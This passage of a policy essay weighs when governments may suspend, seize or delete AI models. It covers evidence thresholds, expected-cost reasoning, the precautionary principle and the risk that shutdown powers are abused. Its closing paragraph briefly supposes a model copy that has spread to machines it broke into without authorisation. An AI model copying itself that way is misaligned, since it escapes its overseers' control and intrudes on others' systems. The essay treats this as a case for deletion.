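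Governments can act sensibly without resolving that paradox. They can require evidence about the particular model, such as a test result or an intercepted plan, that raises the estimated chance of catastrophe well above the background level. This requirement rules out arguments that would apply equally to every model, laboratory and power station. Officials still could not ignore a well-supported 1% chance of extinction, which is not tiny and would justify far more than suspending one model.

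### Precaution about the state

Many governments accept some version of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration, which most countries adopted in 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Supporters of early shutdowns make the same argument about AI.

But shutdown powers can also do serious and lasting damage. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because action and inaction both carry risks. A president who could shut down any model on suspicion could use the threat of a shutdown to control what AI companies build or allow their models to write.

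The events of June 2026 show how easily a government can overlook the dangers of its own power. A week before the order against Fable 5, the White House told national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. As Hendrix observes, the government then made Anthropic cut off allied governments, some of which were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

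Officials can include the risk of abuse in C. Suppose each use of a shutdown power has a 5% chance of leading to an abuse that would cost society $20 billion. That adds $1 billion to the expected cost of the $2 billion suspension and raises the threshold from 0.4% to 0.6%. Safeguards such as published criteria and quick access to a judge would make abuse less likely, so a government with better safeguards could justify acting on a smaller danger.

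Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can safely hold powerful AI without checks on both. He suggests that anyone facing hostile government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI officials use against them. For a company fighting a suspension, that might include its own suspended model.

### What officials should have to show

One credible warning should be enough to justify a temporary limit on the dangerous feature, as long as the limit causes little disruption and testing continues. To suspend the whole model, officials should normally need a second, independent source, such as evidence that someone is already misusing it. If people could die while officials wait for that source, they could suspend the model on the first warning and lift the order within days unless they confirmed the danger. In either case, they should have to explain in writing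 why a milder measure would not be enough and what attackers would use instead.

Before a seizure, officials should have to show that the holder can't or won't keep the model secure, and that the state can. Destroying the last copies should require a full hearing and a judge's finding that even secure storage would leave too much danger.

The rule should be different for a copy that has spread to machines it broke into. Almost nothing is lost by deleting that copy if the developer still has the original, so officials should need little more than proof that it is there and that nobody authorised it.
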